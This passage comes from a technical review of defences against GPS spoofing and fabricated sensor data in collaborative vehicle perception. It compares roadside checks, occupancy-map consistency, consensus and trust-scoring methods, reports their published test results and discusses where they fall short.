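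A spacing of 5 m is longer than most cars, but the double difference does not require a known spacing, so two nearby vehicles could in principle exchange pseudoranges and run the test together. The method assumes no reflected signals, which is unrealistic in a city, and it assumes that each receiver tracks the genuine and false signals at the same time. If the false signals are so strong that a receiver loses the genuine ones, the software can identify the attack but cannot recover the position.

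Both spacing checks assume a single transmitting antenna, so the group attack by Tibaldo and colleagues could evade them.

### Checking GPS against roadside units

Wang, Hong and Ban tested a check that uses roadside units as the independent reference. Each unit broadcasts its coordinates. As a vehicle moves, it repeatedly estimates its distance from the unit using the strength of the unit's radio signal, then computes its position from these distances and its own motion. Beyond the unit's 500 m range, the vehicle predicts its position from the last roadside measurement and its inertial sensors.

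The detector compares each GPS position with this GPS-free prediction. An Isolation Forest, a machine-learning method, then looks for unusual combinations of the difference between the two (the residual), the prediction's uncertainty and the usual chi-squared score from the localisation filter. It repeatedly splits the data at random values, and an unusual sample tends to be isolated after fewer splits.

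If the detector raises an alarm, the vehicle stops using GPS and resets its filter to the roadside-based position. The reset matters because a slow attack may have shifted the filter's estimate before the alarm, and only ignoring GPS from then on would leave that error in place.

Wang, Hong and Ban tested the method on 53 simulated vehicle trajectories in Seattle and 15 real trajectories from cars and trucks. They simulated the sensor measurements and the spoofing for both sets. One attack added a constant 4 m offset, and the other added an offset that grew by 7% with each GPS update. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of false GPS measurements detected).

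| Detector | Simulated trajectories, constant offset | Simulated, growing offset | Real trajectories, constant offset | Real, growing offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared test | 0.56 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.44 |
| Cumulative-sum test | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| Isolation Forest with roadside data | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.73 |

Most of the improvement appears to come from the roadside data. In simulation, another machine-learning detector's score against the growing offset rose from 0.48 to 0.72 with the same data.

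On the real trajectories, the Isolation Forest detected 67% of false measurements in the growing attack, and 83% of its alarms were correct. It missed six false GPS updates, over about six seconds, before its first detection. The first false offset was about 1.07 m, large enough to harm collaborative detection if it reached the shared pose in full. The test therefore doesn't show how the Isolation Forest would respond to an attack that grew from a few centimetres.

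Gaps in roadside coverage also make detection worse. In simulation, the F1 score for the growing attack was 0.83 with roadside units 1,000 m apart, where their ranges just meet. At 2,000 m, it fell to 0.62, and the detection delay rose from three updates to six.

Wang, Hong and Ban encrypt the messages and assume that the roadside data are secure. Encryption protects the coordinates in a message, but the vehicle computes the distance from the strength of the radio signal. An attacker who could alter that strength might make the vehicle compute a false distance without changing the message. The check also protects only honest vehicles, because a dishonest collaborator can ignore its result.

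### Checking GPS with other vehicles

On roads without roadside units, other connected vehicles could serve as references. Wang, Li and Wang (2025), in *GPS Attack Detection and Defense for Secure Localization of Automated Vehicles*, first designed a learned attack that evades a Kalman filter with a chi-squared detector. They then searched data from vehicle-to-vehicle communication for wrong GPS positions using density clustering, which groups nearby points and treats isolated points as outliers.

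After an alarm, the vehicle estimates its position from several neighbours' data. The researchers tested the system in closed-loop simulation with three real driving datasets. They report that it detects attacks faster and more accurately than existing methods and accurately estimates the attacked vehicle's position. The study evaluates localisation and does not measure whether the correction restores collaborative detection.

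The approach needs nearby neighbours with trustworthy position data. An earlier study, *Detection and Mitigation of GPS Attack via Cooperative Localization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), applied a chi-squared trust check to neighbours' position data before using them. This should stop a single bad position from corrupting the correction, but several vehicles with the same false shift could still confirm one another's positions.

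A vehicle can also apply clustering without data from neighbouring vehicles. *GPS Spoofing Attack Detection in Autonomous Vehicles Using Adaptive DBSCAN* (Mohammadi, Ahmari and colleagues, 2025) continually adjusts the clustering distance based on recent differences between GPS and in-vehicle sensors. This could reduce false alarms when GPS quality changes, but a slow attack could escape detection by gradually increasing those differences and so widening the clustering distance.

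### Comparing occupied and empty space

A dishonest collaborator can pass any pose check by reporting its true position and falsifying its sensor data instead. Collaborative Anomaly Detection (CAD), the defence in *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception*, therefore checks the contents of the fused picture.

Each vehicle first builds a map of the road from its own LiDAR. It removes points that belong to the ground or lie off the road, groups the rest into objects, and marks their outlines as occupied. It divides its surroundings into narrow sectors and, in each one, marks the space between itself and the nearest object as free. It marks everything behind an object or more than about 50 m away as unknown.

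The vehicles share these maps, which take up about 10 kB each, with estimates of how the objects are moving. The ego vehicle uses the motion estimates to bring all the maps to the same moment. It then makes two comparisons:

- **Map against map.** If one vehicle marks an area as free and another marks it as occupied, at least one of them is wrong. The ego vehicle trusts its own map and otherwise treats the disputed area as unknown.
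- **Detections against the merged map.** A detected box in free space may be a fake object, and an occupied area without a box may contain an object that an attacker has removed.

In both comparisons, CAD ignores conflicts that cover only a small area. The whole process took 92 ms on an in-vehicle computer, so it can finish within one LiDAR cycle.

The researchers tested CAD on 300 simulated scenarios with fake objects and 300 with removed objects. Each scenario had three to five vehicles, including one attacker, and the target was within 30 m of the victim. The attacker could also falsify its own map to make it consistent with the attack.

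In the paper's headline result, CAD detected 91.5% of attacks with a false-positive rate of 3%. The detailed results in the table are lower and vary between attacks. The third column also includes detector errors that no attacker caused.

| Attack | Attacks detected | All fake and missed objects detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early fusion, fake object | 83.8% | 80.9% | 2.0% |
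| Early fusion, removed object | 81.2% | 38.0% | 5.6% |
| Intermediate fusion, fake object | 83.4% | 80.1% | 2.0% |
| Intermediate fusion, removed object | 83.6% | 42.5% | 2.2% |
| Late fusion, fake object | 80.8% | 84.8% | 2.7% |

The headline figure may be based on individual anomalies, whereas the second column is based on whole scenarios. The figures for all missed objects are low mostly because they include ordinary misses beyond the range of the maps.

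Sharing maps improved the rates in the third column by 7–14 percentage points compared with using only the ego vehicle's own map. Adding a second attacker reduced the detection rate by an average of 5%. Small objects caused more false alarms because normal map errors are large compared with a pedestrian.

For the real-world tests, the researchers drove three cars with LiDAR and GPS at Mcity, a test site in Michigan, and recorded eight scenarios. They then used the recordings to emulate data sharing, the attacks and the defence. In one scenario, a fake vehicle made Baidu Apollo's driving software stop the victim's car during a right turn. The fake vehicle was in the victim's blind spot, but another car could see that the space was empty. CAD identified the anomaly when it was 15 m from the victim.

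In another scenario, the attacker hid an approaching car while the victim was merging from a parking space, and Apollo reported a collision. CAD gave a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential impact. In the remaining scenarios, it detected the attack at least 1.5 seconds before a collision or hard braking. The tests show that the method can process real sensor data in time to be useful, but eight selected scenarios cannot give a reliable detection rate for ordinary roads.

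### Would an occupancy check catch a false pose?

The CAD study excludes GPS spoofing from its threat model, but it tested random pose errors of up to 0.2 m and 0.2°. These lowered the detection rate by 3.1 percentage points and raised the false-positive rate by 0.2 points. The test shows that CAD tolerates normal localisation errors, but it doesn't show whether CAD can detect an attack on localisation.

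A larger false pose could create visible conflicts. If it shifts a car 4.5 m long and 2 m wide sideways by 1.118 m, the displaced box covers about 5.0 m² of new ground. A lengthwise shift of the same distance covers only 2.2 m². The PosePert study used an alarm threshold of about 2.7 m² for its occupancy check, so the sideways shift could trigger an alarm but the lengthwise one would not.

A false pose moves the collaborator's whole map, so it should also leave a distinctive pattern. If several conflicts are consistent with the same shift, the software could attribute them to the pose rather than to individual objects. CAD does not look for this pattern. It would treat disputed areas as unknown, so one spoofed but honest collaborator could reduce the area that CAD checks.

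An error in an area that only the collaborator can see would cause no conflict. In the simulated scenarios, honest vehicles' maps covered 99.9% of the area within 10 m of the victim and 95.6% within 30 m. This coverage depends on several connected vehicles being nearby, which will be unusual while few cars share data.

### Consensus and comparisons over time

Many defences compare the fused detections with what the ego vehicle detects alone. Consensus methods such as ROBOSAC and CP-Guard test different groups of collaborators to find those whose data agree with the ego vehicle's. But disagreement isn't always a sign of an attack, because useful collaborators add objects that the ego vehicle cannot see.

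*GCP* (Tao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that exploits this problem. A dishonest collaborator analyses the ego vehicle's shared features to estimate which areas the vehicle sees poorly, then concentrates its changes there, where the vehicle has little evidence against a false detection.

The GCP defence makes two comparisons. The spatial check compares the fused detections with the ego vehicle's own and accounts for the vehicle's confidence in each area. The temporal check uses a neural network, trained on how objects normally move across several frames, to reconstruct recent motion in low-confidence areas. A large reconstruction error suggests abnormal motion. A statistical test combines the results and limits the expected share of false accusations among flagged agents.

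In tests on V2X-Sim, GCP improved AP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 by up to 34.69% over earlier defences against this attack, and by 5–8% against other attacks. All of these attacks altered feature maps. GCP's spatial check might detect a false pose when both agents see the same objects, but slow drift would barely change the motion that its temporal check examines.

PRBI, the defence in *All Vehicles Can Lie*, does not assume that the ego vehicle's data are correct. It compares the current detections with those from the last frame it accepted. The similarity score is the number of matching boxes divided by the total number of boxes in the two frames, counting each matching pair once. If each frame contains ten boxes and nine match, the score is 9/11, or 0.82. Normal frames scored about 0.8 on average, while frames with falsified features rarely exceeded 0.3.

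When the score falls too low, PRBI divides the vehicles into two groups, fuses each group's data separately and compares both results with the reference frame. It then records whether each vehicle's group passed. An honest vehicle may sometimes fail because it shares a group with an attacker, but it should pass more often over time. PRBI also estimates the number of attackers from the share of checks that pass:

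estimated attackers = log₂(1 / share that pass)

If a quarter pass, for example, the estimate is two. The software puts that many of the most suspicious vehicles in one group and the rest in the other, then repeats the process until the estimate settles. PRBI averaged 2.5 checks per frame and restored detection precision to 79.4–86.9% of its level before the attack.

These tests also used altered features. A false pose that drifted 5 cm a second would move a box only half a centimetre between frames, so almost every box would still match. A sudden shift might be easier to detect. If it displaced three of ten boxes enough to prevent a match, the score would fall to 7/13, or 0.54, between the normal and attacked values. PRBI also assumes that its first frame is correct, so a pose that was false from the start would become part of the reference.

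### Trust over time and wrongful exclusion

Robots that work together for hours can build up more evidence than cars that meet for a few seconds. A simple trust score starts at 0.5 and counts the checks that an agent passes and fails:

trust = (passes + 1) / (passes + failures + 2)

After 100 passes, an agent has a trust score of 0.99. If it then becomes dishonest or an attacker spoofs it, it must fail more than 100 checks before its score drops below 0.5. One remedy is to give older results less weight. If each new check reduces the weight of all earlier ones by 10%, a long record of passes gives a score of 0.92, and seven failures in a row bring it below 0.5. But discounting old results also lets an attacker recover trust quickly by alternating false data with honest data. Tao and colleagues note this pattern in earlier research.

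*All Vehicles Can Lie* describes MATE, a method that updates its trust in each agent according to how well that agent's observations agree with those of others. It tracks objects and estimates which ones each agent should be able to see, so it doesn't have to penalise an agent for failing to report a hidden object. An attacker could respond with smaller position errors, as the robots in the study by Francos and colleagues do.

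For GPS spoofing, a single trust score combines the reliability of an agent's position with that of its sensor data. Separate scores for pose and sensor data would let the ego vehicle reject the reported position and align the sensor data another way. The vehicle could also start trusting the agent's position again soon after the attack ends.

Excluding an honest collaborator can worsen detection, especially of distant objects, most of which the ego vehicle's own LiDAR missed on V2V4Real. If the ego vehicle has only one collaborator, a false alarm removes all the benefit of collaboration.

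When attacks are rare, most alarms will be false even if the pose check is fairly accurate. Suppose spoofing affects one in 1,000 encounters, and the check detects 90% of those attacks but wrongly flags 1% of honest encounters. Out of 100,000 encounters, it would correctly flag 90 and wrongly flag 999, so about 8% of its alarms would be real. In many cases, it would therefore be better to first realign the flagged agent's data or give them less weight, and exclude the agent only if the conflict persists.

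An attacker could also exploit exclusion by spoofing the ego vehicle's GPS, which would make the vehicle disagree with every honest collaborator. If its software always trusted its own position, it could reject all of them and lose sight of the hidden car without receiving any false sensor data.

### What a signature can prove

A digital signature proves who sent a pose and that nobody changed it afterwards, but not that the pose is correct. Tao and colleagues make a similar point about dishonest collaborators, which can sign false data with their valid credentials.

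Trusted execution environments use protected hardware to isolate software from other programs on the same computer. They could make it harder for a dishonest owner to alter the shared features, although *On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* describes them as difficult to deploy and vulnerable to side-channel attacks. They would not stop false satellite signals either, because the wrong position enters through the receiver before the protected software processes it.

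Signatures still support the other checks. Without reliable identities, one attacker could pretend to be several vehicles and outvote the honest ones. Signed messages could also help agents prove that a collaborator sent different data to different recipients, a tactic that can defeat majority voting. The US security system for vehicle communication that Wang, Hong and Ban describe can revoke the certificates of vehicles that misbehave. But revoking the certificate of a collaborator whose GPS is spoofed would remove an honest vehicle without stopping the attacker from spoofing others.
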